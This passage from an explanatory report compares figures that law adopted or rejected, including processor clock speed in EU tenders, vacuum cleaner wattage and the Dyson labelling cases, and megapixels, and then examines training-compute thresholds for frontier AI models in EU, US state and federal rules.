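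The 2,048 chips DeepSeek used had a combined TPP of about 32 million, 2.7 times the 2026 threshold for data centres. A Chinese company that wanted to rent that much computing power in a single foreign data centre today would depend on the operator getting the chips under licence.

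## Clock speed, vacuum cleaners and megapixels: figures that law rejected or left alone

While American export officials were calculating computer speeds with a formula, many European public bodies asked suppliers for computers with a minimum clock speed. The European Commission objected, and several governments told their buyers to stop. Vacuum cleaner makers competed on motor watts until the EU capped motor power, but a court annulled the energy label introduced with the cap. Camera makers still advertise megapixels, mostly under voluntary guidelines. Comparing these figures with the ones that became law helps to explain why lawmakers adopt some and not others.

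### Clock speed and work per tick

A processor's clock rate, its ticks per second, leaves out how much the chip does on each tick. One gigahertz (GHz) is a billion ticks per second. The University of Vermont's *Basic performance metrics* gives the standard equation:

time = instructions in the program × ticks per instruction × length of one tick

If two chips run the same instructions, the work each does per second is its clock rate multiplied by the number of instructions it completes per tick.

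In late 2001 Intel's fastest Pentium 4 ran at 2 GHz. The fastest Athlon XP from its main rival, Advanced Micro Devices (AMD), ran at 1.53 GHz. The hardware site AnandTech tested both and found the Athlon about 10 per cent faster, according to InformIT. The Athlon must then have done about 1.44 times as much per tick (1.1 × 2 ÷ 1.53). Suppose, for easy sums, that the Pentium completed one instruction per tick:

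| | Pentium 4 | Athlon XP |
|---|---|---|
| Clock rate | 2 GHz | 1.53 GHz |
| Instructions per tick | 1 | 1.44 |
| Instructions per second | 2 billion | 2.2 billion |
| Time for a program of 20 billion instructions | 10 seconds | 9.1 seconds |

A buyer who asked for at least 2 GHz would have excluded the faster chip.

Intel had split the handling of each instruction into 20 short stages, like an assembly line. Short stages allow a faster clock. But when a chip wrongly predicts which way a program will branch, it has to discard the half-finished instructions on the line, and a longer line holds more of them.

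Chip designers had faced a choice for years between a faster clock and more instructions per tick. Microprocessor Report (1999) reported that in 1993 "speed demon" chips ran at 100 to 200 megahertz and started one or two instructions per tick, while "brainiac" chips started three or four but ran at no more than 66 megahertz. By those figures, the best speed demon could start 400 million instructions a second, the best brainiac 264 million, and the weakest speed demon only 100 million.

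AMD named its 1.53 GHz chip the Athlon XP 1800+. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported AMD's explanation that the number showed how the chip compared with a competing processor running at 1,800 MHz. ITBusiness.ca's *Is Megahertz Enough?* describes the comparison as one with AMD's own chips. If the competitor was the Pentium 4, the number understated the chip's performance, since the 1800+ beat a Pentium at 2,000 MHz. But buyers now had a figure that looked like megahertz and came from AMD's own calculations. A writer for eWeek understood AMD's reasons but thought that more numbers might confuse people.

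### Minimum clock speeds in public tenders

AMD complained to the European Commission in October 2003 that public buyers favoured Intel. By April 2004 the Commission had opened formal proceedings against Germany and Italy and was looking at seven other countries, according to The Irish Times' *Intel tenders under scrutiny*. Commission spokesman Jonathan Todd said that thousands of tenders across the EU specified Intel chips, by name or indirectly.

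In October 2004 the Commission sent formal letters to France, the Netherlands, Finland and Sweden. IT World Canada's *E.U. asks countries to justify using Intel chips* describes the tenders that prompted them. Amsterdam and three Finnish universities specified Intel processors, and the Swedish police wanted "Intel Centrino or equivalent". About a dozen French tenders asked for either Intel "or equivalent" or a clock rate above a minimum.

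The Commission had a separate legal objection to each kind of wording. EU procurement rules let a buyer name a brand only if there was no other way to describe the product precisely, and buyers could describe processors by their performance. A minimum clock rate didn't name a brand, so the European Commission (2004) relied instead on Article 28 of the EC Treaty, which prohibited barriers to trade between member states. It argued that clock rate alone was not enough to assess a computer's performance. AMD made its processors in Dresden, so a French tender that excluded them kept out German goods. In CRN's *EU Probes Government Procurement Favoring Intel-based Computers*, Todd said that buyers could specify the performance they wanted, but not something only one manufacturer could supply.

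Several governments changed their purchasing instructions without waiting for a court. According to The Register's *France bans Intel-only IT contracts*, the French economics ministry told purchasing managers not to set a minimum in megahertz or gigahertz and suggested the phrase "x86 processor". The phrase was fair to both Intel and AMD, which both make x86 chips, but it did not specify a speed.

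Germany followed in December 2004, according to The Register's *Germany bans 'Intel only' IT tenders* (2004). Evertiq's *AMD welcomes European move toward more competitives*, which is largely AMD's own statement, quotes the German guidance as calling frequency "only one criterion out of several". German officials offered model wording that asked for a minimum score on either of two benchmarks, with a different minimum for each. Italy chose a single benchmark, SYSmark 2004, which times a computer on office software. The Commission later sent Spain a similar letter, saying that clock rate was a fair guide only in combination with instructions per clock, according to *EC Sides With AMD in Brand-Name Issue*.

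AMD's statement also cited a Commission study in which open procurement had cut prices by around 30 per cent. That figure covered public purchasing in general, so it does not show how much governments overpaid for computers with Intel chips.

Benchmarks were a better guide than clock rate, but they were easier to skew. A score depends on which programs the authors include and how they weight them, and an industry consortium that included Intel wrote the SYSmark benchmark. AMD resigned from the consortium in 2011, saying that the latest version did not give customers a reliable measurement. The software used to prepare a benchmark also matters. In 2009 the FTC accused Intel of redesigning its compiler, which turns programmers' code into instructions for the chip, so that programs ran worse on rivals' processors. Intel settled the following year and agreed to warn software developers about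 the difference. A benchmark prepared with such a compiler would have understated the performance of AMD's chips, and a purchasing officer could not have seen this from the score.

The German model wording did not guarantee that its two minimum scores were equally hard to reach, so a supplier could choose the test that suited its machine. Benchmarks made from real software also go out of date with that software, whereas clock rates do not.

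### Vacuum cleaner watts

A vacuum cleaner's input power is the electricity it draws, in watts. Shoppers assumed that more watts meant better cleaning, and manufacturers encouraged this belief by advertising ever more powerful models, according to the European Commission's *Vacuum Cleaners*. Average input power reached about 1,800 watts around 2010. But a 2009 study for the Commission had found that input power and suction power were among the worst predictors of how much dust a cleaner picks up. Airflow was a better predictor, and brushing was the best.

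In 2013 the EU adopted two regulations on vacuum cleaners. One banned models above 1,600 watts from September 2014 and above 900 watts from September 2017, and set a minimum for cleaning performance. The other required a label that graded energy efficiency, carpet cleaning, hard-floor cleaning and the dust blown back out, and gave the noise level. The regulators had turned watts, the old sales figure, into a legal limit, but the label did not show them, as the campaign group Coolproducts pointed out.

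The average power of vacuum cleaners fell sharply. The Commission gives two figures for the 2020 average, 700 and 948 watts, and says that cleaning did not suffer. It estimates the electricity saved that year at 11.7 terawatt-hours, but this assumes that average power would otherwise have kept rising to 2,300 watts.

Watts were a poor proxy for clean carpets and a good one for electricity use, which was what the cap was for.

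### Dyson v Commission

The label did not last as long. Dyson, a British company, makes bagless "cyclonic" cleaners, which spin the dust out of the air instead of trapping it in a bag. It argued that bagged machines lose performance as they fill, and that the official test did not show this because testers started with an empty container. Dyson's complaint was that the test overrated its competitors' cleaners, not that it underrated its own.

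The Commission had written the label rules under a 2010 directive passed by the European Parliament and member states. A regulation of this kind may fill in details of the parent law but may not depart from its essential elements. The directive was meant to inform buyers about energy consumption "during use".

Dyson sued in October 2013. Two years later the General Court, which hears most challenges to Commission decisions, dismissed the case because Dyson had not shown that a more reliable and reproducible test existed (General Court of the European Union, *Dyson's action for annulment of the regulation on energy labelling*, 2015). The court had treated the dispute as being about whether the Commission had used its discretion badly.

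On appeal in 2017, the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, ruled that this was the wrong question, because Dyson was arguing that the Commission had no power to choose an empty container, however carefully it had weighed the options. The court held that "during use" meant actual conditions of use, so the Commission had to choose a test as close as possible to those conditions, with some dust in the container, while taking account of scientific validity.

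The case went back to the General Court, which decided in *Dyson v Commission* (2018) that a lawful test had to use a partly full container and produce scientifically valid results. An empty container failed the first requirement, so the judges did not need to consider validity. The Commission had argued that only an empty container gave results that different laboratories could compare. The court replied that if no valid test with dust existed, the Commission could have asked the legislature to change the directive.

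The judges could not strike out only the test method, because all the information on the label was meant to come from it. They therefore annulled the whole regulation. The wattage caps were in the other regulation and stayed in force.

Dyson then claimed damages, later put at €176 million, and lost. In *Dyson and Others v Commission* (2021), the General Court examined the question it had skipped in 2018 and found real reasons to doubt the available test with dust. Testers had to feed dust into the machine until its "full" indicator came on, the pressure inside fell by 40 per cent, or the dust reached 100 grams per litre of usable space. Two cleaners could therefore reach the test with very different amounts of dust inside. An international working group had discussed the method for years without settling it. Later trials found that, as testers added dust, results varied more between laboratories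 and cleaners tended to use less electricity, which partly offset the loss in cleaning. The court concluded that the Commission's error was excusable. The Court of Justice dismissed Dyson's appeal in January 2024, according to The Independent's *Dyson loses appeal in fight for £150m damages over vacuum cleaner labelling*.

Together, the rulings mean that the Commission broke the law by choosing a repeatable test over a realistic one when it had good grounds to think it could not have both. American officials faced the same choice with fuel economy. They kept repeatable tests and corrected the label figures afterwards. The Commission might have tried something similar for dust, but a uniform correction would not have satisfied Dyson, which wanted buyers to see the differences between machines.

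Testing vacuum cleaners with empty containers seems to have mattered less than the lawsuit suggested. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum* (2023) accompanied draft rules that would bring back a label, lower the power cap to 750 watts and require tests with the container filled to 100 grams per litre. In trials by an industry association, a partly filled container reduced carpet dust pick-up by 1.4 percentage points on average. Moving the cleaner back and forth three times instead of five reduced it by much more, 5.6 per cent. An average can hide a few machines that clog badly, though, and Dyson said it had sent the Commission data in 2012 showing a significant decline in performance.

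Under the draft, the new label would show electricity use but not cleaning results. The Commission was still assessing the likely effects in April 2025, according to its *Implementation of the Ecodesign and Energy Labelling Working Plan 2022-2024* (2025). It had until the end of 2026 to finish the new power limits under the old procedure, and warned that it might miss that date for some products on its list.

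### Megapixels

A megapixel is a million pixels, and a camera's count is roughly the number of light-sensitive spots on its sensor. ISO's *Digital imaging* (2025), an international standard for describing consumer cameras, defines several pixel counts. Total pixels include some that the maker keeps dark. Effective pixels are those in the area that captures the picture, and makers may also count a surrounding ring of pixels that helps with processing. Recorded pixels are those in the stored photograph.

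A camera's megapixel figure can depend heavily on which pixels the seller counts. Laser Focus World's *DIGITAL CAMERAS* describes a Fuji camera that the company sold as having 12.3 million effective pixels, of which only 6.17 million were ordinary ones. The rest were smaller, less sensitive pixels beside them that recorded very bright areas, so they added little fine detail.

Even an accurate megapixel count is a limited guide to detail, which depends on the number of pixels along each side. A camera needs four times the megapixels to resolve lines half as far apart. Going from 12 to 24 megapixels increases the pixels along each side by only about 41 per cent.

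Sensor size also limits the benefit of more megapixels. On a 24-megapixel sensor the size of a 35-millimetre film frame, 36 by 24 millimetres, each pixel has 36 square micrometres to collect light. On a 6.4 by 4.8 millimetre sensor with the same number of pixels, each has about 1.3. At the same exposure, each pixel on the smaller sensor receives about 1/28 as much light, so its signal is noisier.

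The lens sets a further limit, because light spreads slightly as it passes through an opening. Even a perfect lens turns a point into a small disc:

disc diameter = 2.44 × wavelength × f-number

The f-number is the lens's focal length divided by the width of its opening. For green light at f/2, the disc is about 2.7 micrometres wide. The pixels on the small sensor are only 1.1 micrometres apart, so one point of light spreads across more than two of them. Extra pixels would mostly record the same blur more finely.

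The industry settled on guidelines for stating megapixel counts. Japan's camera makers published a draft in 2007, according to Imaging Resource's *CIPA publishes spec guidelines draft* (2007), and ANSI's *Photography* (2015) covers American labels and advertising. ISO's committee based its standard on the Japanese document but declined to set minimum values, arguing that they would hold back technical progress and limit customers' choice. Industry bodies have an interest in that view, but a minimum megapixel count would have pushed makers towards cramming more pixels onto small sensors.

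Pixel counts do appear in some official rules. The US State Department requires digital visa photographs to be at least 600 by 600 pixels, and California requires licensed cannabis businesses to install security cameras with a resolution of at least 1,280 by 720. The purpose is to let officials recognise a face. Both minimums are below one megapixel, far less than camera makers advertise.

### What gets a figure into law

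Five factors might determine whether lawmakers adopt a sales figure: harm to people outside the sale, a figure that officials can read before the sale, an agreed test, industry support, and a correlation between the figure and what the law is meant to address. The table applies three of these to the main cases. Its entries are rough judgements, and it is only a weak test of the factors because the same cases suggested them.

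| Figure | Harm outside the sale? | Agreed test at the start? | Follows the law's purpose? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| British tax horsepower | No, the aim was revenue | Yes, a club formula | At first | Tax for 37 years |
| Amplifier watts | No | No | Partly | Disclosure rule |
| US miles per gallon | Yes, oil use | Yes | Roughly | Label and fleet limit |
| Peak computing speed | Yes, foreign weapons | Yes, a formula | Poorly | Export limit |
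| US broadband speed | Yes, unserved homes | No | Poorly | Subsidy map |
| Processor clock speed | No | Yes | Poorly | Dropped from tenders |
| Vacuum cleaner watts | Yes, electricity use | Yes | Closely | Cap |
| Vacuum cleaner label | Yes, electricity use | Only with no dust | Partly | Annulled |
| Megapixels | No | Yes, for counting | Poorly | Voluntary guidelines |

Officials could read all of these figures before a sale, so availability before a sale cannot explain why some failed. It does explain why the law leaves out other measures, such as the fuel a car burns on the road. That would be a better basis for a limit than any laboratory result, but nobody knows it until someone has bought the car and driven it.

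Harm to people other than the buyer mostly affects the kind of law. Where an inflated figure hurt only the buyer, as with amplifiers, governments told sellers how to state it. They generally reserved limits for figures linked to oil, electricity or weapons. Nebraska's tractor law is an exception, because the state refused permits solely to protect buyers. The British horsepower tax is another exception.

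An agreed test is neither necessary nor enough for a figure to become a legal measure. The FTC wrote its own rule for audio watts after the industry had failed for almost twenty years to agree on how to measure them, and American broadband officials adopted a legal measure without a test. Clock speed did not become a legal measure, although nobody disputed how to measure it.

Industry support matters most when it is divided. Clock speed favoured Intel over AMD, and testing vacuum cleaners with an empty container favoured Dyson's rivals over Dyson. AMD and Dyson had the money and the motive to fight, which an ordinary buyer does not. But Volkswagen failed to stop the uniform correction to American mileage labels, which put it at a disadvantage, and the horsepower tax penalised American cars in Britain for decades. AMD and Dyson could also appeal to a higher law that the figure had to satisfy,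 which was a treaty that protected trade in AMD's case and a directive with the words "during use" in Dyson's. American carmakers have no such argument against the fleet test, because Congress itself fixed it at the 1975 procedure. The availability of a higher law is therefore a sixth factor, and it was probably the decisive one for the two rejected figures.

How well a figure serves a law's purpose is a surprisingly poor predictor of whether the law keeps it. The US limit on theoretical computer speed has lasted since 1991, although officials knew early on that real performance varied widely. It has lasted partly because every replacement they considered had its own problems, whereas public buyers who gave up clock speed could use existing benchmarks instead. Britain's horsepower formula had stopped reflecting real power long before the government dropped it, but by then carmakers had designed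 their engines around it.

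## Training compute as the legal mark of a frontier AI model

Export rules limit how fast an AI chip can work, while laws on AI developers use the total arithmetic done to train a model. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the two measures to a car's speed and the distance it has travelled. They are easy to confuse. *Toward a Federal Framework*, a comparison of AI laws by the Washington think tank CSIS, defines FLOPs as operations "per second", which would make training compute a speed.

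Lawmakers write these totals as powers of ten. The number 10²⁵ is a 1 followed by 25 zeros, and 10²⁶ is ten times as much. Depending on the law, a developer whose model exceeds the threshold must notify regulators, publish a safety plan or assess whether the model could contribute to a disaster.

### From parameter counts to training compute

AI developers used to advertise their models' parameter counts, meaning how many numbers training adjusts. OpenAI presented GPT-3 in 2020 as a model with 175 billion parameters, and in 2021 Microsoft and Nvidia announced one with 530 billion and called it the largest of its kind. Like megapixels, parameter counts were easy to compare but a limited guide to quality. In 2022 DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, trained a 70-billion-parameter model, Chinchilla, that outperformed its earlier 280-billion-parameter model, Gopher. DeepMind had trained Chinchilla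 on about 1.4 trillion tokens (fragments of words) and Gopher on only 300 billion.

Training compute takes both quantities into account. For a standard language model,

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Each parameter takes part in roughly one multiplication and one addition when the model processes a token. Working out how to correct the parameter takes about four more operations, for a total of six. The formula gives 5.0×10²³ operations for Gopher and 5.9×10²³ for Chinchilla, so training them took about the same amount of compute, even though Gopher had four times as many parameters.

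Sellers seldom advertise a model's training compute. Researchers commonly published it alongside their models until competition made companies secretive, according to the policy researcher Lennart Heim's *(Training) Compute Thresholds* (2024). Figures for models such as GPT-4 are therefore outsiders' estimates. The closest thing to a sales claim came from Elon Musk's company xAI, which announced in February 2025 that it had trained Grok 3 with ten times the compute of earlier leading models but did not give a total.

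The EU's AI Act still uses parameter counts in places. Recital 98, an introductory passage, treats a model with at least a billion parameters and a large amount of training data as "general-purpose". Developers must give the number of parameters in their technical documentation, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing. The European Commission must also consider a list of criteria when it decides whether to classify a model trained with less compute as a systemic risk. The number of parameters is first on that list and compute is third, according to the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu.

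In 2025, the Commission converted the billion-parameter threshold into training compute when it had to say which models the general rules cover. Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) reports that the consultation draft suggested 10²² floating-point operations. The final version, the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), set the threshold at 10²³ after dropping example models that universities and non-profits had trained purely for research.

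The eight remaining examples show that the number of training operations per parameter varies widely. One language model with 3.8 billion parameters used 7.5×10²² operations, while another with one billion used 6.5×10²³, or 33 times as many per parameter. The Commission calls the threshold only "indicative" and adds that the model must be able to generate language, images or video. A speech transcription system that used 10²⁴ operations is not general-purpose, because it does only one thing.

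### Estimating a training run

A developer can also work out training compute from its chips:

training compute = number of chips × seconds in use × peak rate × share of peak achieved

Suppose a company trains a model for 90 days on 10,000 chips, each with a peak rate of 9.9×10¹⁴ operations a second, about that of Nvidia's H100. If the chips average 40 per cent of their peak, the total is 10,000 × 7,776,000 seconds × 9.9×10¹⁴ × 0.4, or about 3.1×10²⁵ operations. This is about three times the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, which the company would cross after about 29 days. To reach 10²⁶ in 90 days, it would need about 32,500 chips.

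Chips run below their peak speed in practice, and the share of peak achieved corrects for this. American export officials approximated the same correction in 2006 with a flat factor of 0.3. The developer measures the share for each training run, but outsiders have to guess it. Changing the guess from 30 to 50 per cent raises the example's total from 2.3×10²⁵ to 3.8×10²⁵ operations.

The Commission accepts either method if the estimate is accurate to within 30 per cent. A developer that reports 9.0×10²⁴ operations may therefore have used almost 1.2×10²⁵, which is above the threshold, without breaking the rules on estimating. All operations count equally, whatever the length of the numbers, whereas the TPP rating for chips gives less weight to operations on shorter numbers.

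The two methods give similar estimates for DeepSeek's V3 model. DeepSeek reported about 2.79 million chip-hours on Nvidia's H800, whose peak rate matches the H100's. At 40 per cent of peak, that makes 4.0×10²⁴ operations. V3 is a "mixture of experts", which sends each token through only part of the network, so the parameter formula should count only the 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters that are active at a time. With V3's 14.8 trillion training tokens, this gives 3.3×10²⁴ operations, while counting all 671 billion would wrongly give 6.0×10²⁵. Both sound estimates are well below 10²⁵, although V3's performance was close to that of the leading models.

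### What each law counts

Under Article 51 of the AI Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations is presumed to have "high impact capabilities" and so to pose a systemic risk (European Commission, *Article 51*). Its developer must test it, report serious incidents and protect it against theft. The developer must also notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that the model will exceed the threshold, which can be before training starts. It reports its estimate of the training compute to two significant figures.

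Under the Commission's guidelines, the total includes fine-tuning, which is further training for particular skills, and the compute used to generate private synthetic data, which is training material written by another model. If a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, it counts the compute for all 100. It may leave out safety tests, failed experiments, synthetic data that anyone can download, and the training of any other model whose outputs it used. For the lower 10²³ threshold, the developer counts only the computation that directly changed the model's parameters.

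President Biden's executive order of October 2023 set the first American threshold. It required companies to tell the government about models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations and to share their safety test results. The threshold was much lower, 10²³, for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California then wrote 10²⁶ into a statute, SB 53, and New York and Illinois followed.

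| Rule | Compute line | Company test | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose models | 10²³ (guideline) | None | Applies since August 2025 |
| EU, systemic risk | 10²⁵ | None | Applies since August 2025, with fines possible since August 2026 |
| US executive order | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for biological data | None | Revoked January 2025 |
| US Treasury rule on investment in Chinese AI | Notify above 10²³; banned above 10²⁵, or 10²⁴ for biological data | None | In force since January 2025 |
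| California SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Revenue above $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | In force since January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Same as California | From January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | 10²⁶ | Same as California | From January 2027 |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 text | 10²⁶ | Revenue and AI spending over three years | Bill |

California's total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) or other major change, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a database copy of the law. The law does not mention synthetic data. Every developer above the compute threshold must publish a short report on each new model and tell the state about serious safety incidents. Only those with revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework and summaries of their assessments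 of catastrophic risk. Most of the law's duties apply only to developers that meet both the compute and revenue thresholds, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2025). The required reports do not have to state training compute, so the public cannot check which models the law covers.

Companies that adapt someone else's model are a separate problem, because the original developer did most of the computation. California defines a frontier developer as someone who has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on the model, so a small company that fine-tunes a very large model probably stays outside the law. In the EU, a company that modifies a model takes on a developer's duties if the modification uses more than a third of the original compute. For a model trained with 3×10²⁵ operations, that means more than 10²⁵ operations. The Commission concedes that few modifications may reach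 the one-third threshold today.

New York's first definition, in the law signed in December 2025, required both more than 10²⁶ operations and a compute cost above $100 million. Under the New York State Senate's text, developers were to value the compute at average published American cloud prices at the start of training. The cost test would soon have exempted some models that passed the compute test. At 40 per cent of peak speed, 10²⁶ operations take about 70 million hours on an H100. That costs $126 million at $1.80 an hour, the price Heim assumed in 2024, but less than $100 million at prices below about $1.40 an hour.

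The first version of New York's law also covered smaller models trained on a frontier model's outputs, a technique called distillation. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that 2026 amendments removed both the cost test and the distillation clause and adopted California's revenue test. The changes made it easier to comply with both states' laws, but left neither with a clause aimed at distillation.

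Illinois copied the thresholds in July 2026. Unlike the other two, it also requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*.

### Federal bills and the dispute over 10²⁵

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but its drafts have mostly kept the threshold of 10²⁶ operations while changing which companies they cover. A bipartisan draft of June 2026, the Great American AI Act, would exempt any developer with revenue of $50 million or less, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*. The draft would also block state laws on model development for three years.

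The next version, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), dated 22 July, kept 10²⁶ and counted fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. It sorted developers by both revenue and spending on AI development over the previous 36 months:

- A large developer has revenue above $50 million and has spent at least $1 billion. It must publish a safety framework and pay for a yearly audit.
- A very large developer has revenue above $5 billion and has spent at least $10 billion. A federally licensed organisation must also judge whether its safeguards are adequate.

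Representative Lori Trahan has since proposed a revised version. In early December, the AI policy publication Transformer reported that neither her version nor the rival bills had become law (*The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026).

In October 2026 a third draft bill, which Claude's maker Anthropic had been circulating in Congress, revived the argument over where to set the threshold. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, objected that the bill treated models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations as frontier models and would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley", according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026).

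Sacks has a point about cost. On the same assumptions as before, 10²⁵ operations take about 7 million chip-hours, or $12.6 million in chip rental, which many start-ups could raise. Developing a model costs more, because it also takes staff and failed experiments. But a bill can set the threshold at 10²⁵ operations and still exempt start-ups by adding a revenue or spending test, as the FRONTIER Act does. Without such a test, a low threshold covers more companies every year as chips get cheaper.

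### Why lawmakers chose compute

Heim's case for compute starts from its link with capability. Experiments have found "scaling laws", by which a model's prediction errors fall in a regular way as its compute, data and size grow. A model that makes fewer errors is generally more capable, and a more capable model can do more harm. The link is not smooth, however. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until the skill seemed to appear suddenly at about 2×10²² operations. Some researchers attribute such jumps to the way tests are scored, since a sum that is almost right gets no marks. Either way, a developer cannot tell from a model's compute what skills it has.

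A stronger argument for using training compute is that companies plan large training runs months ahead, so they know the approximate total before they start. In the EU, a developer may therefore have to notify the Commission about a model it has not yet trained. Safety tests can't be run until the model exists, and by then an intruder may have stolen it or it may have caused harm inside the company. A car's laboratory fuel economy result is likewise available before its fuel use on the road is known.

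Compute is also hard to reduce without making the model worse. European carmakers could get a better rating for the same car by taping over gaps in the bodywork, but a developer that trains with half the compute, using the same methods, gets a weaker model. Even if the developer hid the total, the owner of a rented data centre would know how many chips the customer used and for how long, without seeing the model. Heim considers this a route to outside checks. But the EU and California rules do not require a cloud company to confirm the figure, so for now it is self-reported, as the figures behind American broadband maps were.

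The definitions leave developers some room to lower their compute totals. The EU does not count compute used to produce synthetic data that anyone can download, so a developer just above the threshold could publish its synthetic data and subtract the compute used to make it. Rivals would then get the data too, which makes this less tempting.

Finally, compute is expensive, so a high threshold exempts universities and small companies. In their critique *Beyond FLOPs*, Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn, two lawyers at the firm Cravath, object to this particular number but accept that the law needs some clear line. They reason that a vague test with many factors would leave developers unsure whether it covered them.

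### Where compute misjudges a model

Better methods let developers train equally capable models with less computation. Research cited in *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* estimates that algorithmic improvements have the same effect as doubling training compute every nine months. At that pace, matching a model that needed 10²⁶ operations in October 2023, when Biden signed the order, would take about 6×10²⁴ three years later, which is below even the European threshold. Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn cite Griffin, a Google DeepMind design that performed about as well as ordinary models after training on less than a sixth as many tokens.

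Distillation uses even less compute. Suppose a company trains a large model with 5×10²⁵ operations, spends another 10²⁴ generating private examples with it, and uses 3×10²⁴ to train a small model on them. Under the EU rules, the large model's training does not count toward the small model's total, which is 4×10²⁴, below the threshold. In January 2025 DeepSeek trained several existing open models on about 800,000 answers generated with its R1 model and reported large gains in mathematics and coding. Even if each answer had 10,000 tokens, one pass through them would have added less than a thousandth to the training compute of a model already trained on trillions of tokens.

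A third problem is that none of the thresholds in the table count the computation a model uses when it answers, though more of it can let the same model solve harder problems. Since late 2024 developers have sold "reasoning" models that write out long working before they reply. Processing one token takes about two operations per active parameter, so a model with 100 billion active parameters uses about 10¹⁴ operations on a 500-token answer. If it first writes 50,000 tokens of working, it uses about 10¹⁶, a hundred times as much. The thresholds do count the reinforcement learning that teaches a model to reason.

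The research group Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that OpenAI had used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, which it released six months earlier, even though GPT-5 performed better on most tests. Epoch explained that OpenAI had used a smaller model and put more of its effort into training after the main run. It expected training compute to rise again with the next generation. The case shows that ranking two models from the same company by training compute can put the less capable one first, though a single reversal does not refute the link between compute and capability.

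Compute is also a poor measure of the dangers of specialised models. When Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier California bill, in 2024, he argued that small, specialised models could be as dangerous as large ones. Biden's order had tried to address this with a separate threshold for models trained on biological data, and the Treasury's investment rules still have one. California's law has none, and it covers only models trained on broad data, so it would not cover a system trained solely to design proteins, however much compute was used.

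Rosenthal-Larrea and Finn add that developers might stop training just below a threshold and release models that are more error-prone and biased than necessary. This seems unlikely at 10²⁶. A company too small to meet the revenue test would only avoid filing brief reports, and a large one would lose customers to rivals with better-trained models. Chip companies did design products to fit just under export limits, but exceeding those limits could mean losing the Chinese market.

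### How many models are over the line

A fixed threshold also catches more models each year, because companies spend more on training. In April 2024 Heim knew of no public model above 10²⁶. Epoch's estimate for Grok 3, released ten months later, was several times that amount. By June 2025 Epoch had identified more than 30 models above 10²⁵. In the same year it forecast that about ten models would exceed 10²⁶ by 2026 and more than 200 by 2030. All these counts are based on estimates.

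Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025), forecast that between 103 and 306 models will have been trained with more than 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028, and between 45 and 148 with more than 10²⁶. They also considered a moving threshold, covering any model within a factor of ten of the largest training run so far, which would cover only 14 to 16 new models a year. But the largest run may be secret, and a developer could not know in advance where the threshold would be when it finished training.

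The two kinds of ageing call for opposite corrections. If the law is meant to cover only the leading companies, officials should raise the threshold as budgets grow, as the United States repeatedly did with its limit on computer exports. If the law is meant to cover any model that could help someone make a weapon, better algorithms are a reason to lower the threshold. The July FRONTIER Act requires officials to consider advances in algorithms but allows them only to raise the threshold. The European Commission can raise or lower the EU's threshold. California's Department of Technology must recommend any changes by January 2027 and every year after that, but only the legislature can make them.

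### A first filter, or a rule for companies

Heim's answer to many of these objections is that compute should only trigger a closer look, and tests of the model itself should then decide what the developer has to do. A threshold used this way ought to be set low, because a dangerous model below it gets no scrutiny, while a false alarm costs the developer only the price of the tests.

On that reasoning, the European design is the better filter. The developer of a model above 10²⁵ can argue, using evidence such as benchmark scores, that the model is not among the most advanced, and the Commission can classify a model below the threshold as a systemic risk. The standard for "most advanced" moves with the field, so a model at 2×10²⁵ should have an easier case in 2026 than in 2023. However, the developer bears the burden of proof, must meet its duties while it waits for an answer, and cannot argue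 that its own safeguards make the model safe. The American state laws have no such appeal and no way to add a dangerous model below the threshold, but they compensate by imposing lighter duties.

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a more basic change in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (2025). They would decide which companies to regulate partly by how much each spends on AI research and development, and apply the duties to the company's conduct as a whole. Security against theft and staff use of unreleased models, for instance, depend on the company rather than on any single model. A company's spending is also steadier than the compute used to train each new model, so a change in training methods such as OpenAI's in 2025 would not suddenly put a leading developer outside the law.

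Company tests can also misclassify developers. They would miss a small firm that distils a powerful model at low cost. A retailer could meet the spending test by developing harmless product recommendations, which is one reason to keep a model test as well. Revenue is easy to audit, and no company would cut its sales to avoid writing a safety plan. But a laboratory that had raised billions of dollars and sold nothing yet would escape the heaviest duties in California, New York and Illinois. It would also escape those in the July FRONTIER Act, because that bill requires a developer to meet both the revenue test and the spending test.

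## Benchmark scores and accuracy claims in AI law

An official who knows a model's training compute still has to find out what the model can do. The usual tool is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule. AI companies also advertise benchmark scores more than any other figures. In December 2023 Google's chief executive announced that a version of its Gemini model had scored 90.0 per cent on MMLU, and called it the first model to outperform human experts on the test. MMLU has about 15,000 multiple-choice questions on 57 subjects, which students collected from free websites. Meta's Mark Zuckerberg soon boasted that his company's Llama model was "already around 82 MMLU", according to The Markup's *Everyone Is Judging AI by These Tests* (2024).

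Benchmarks now count as evidence under the EU's AI Act, and American authorities have acted against two companies over the accuracy they advertised.

### How testers arrive at a score

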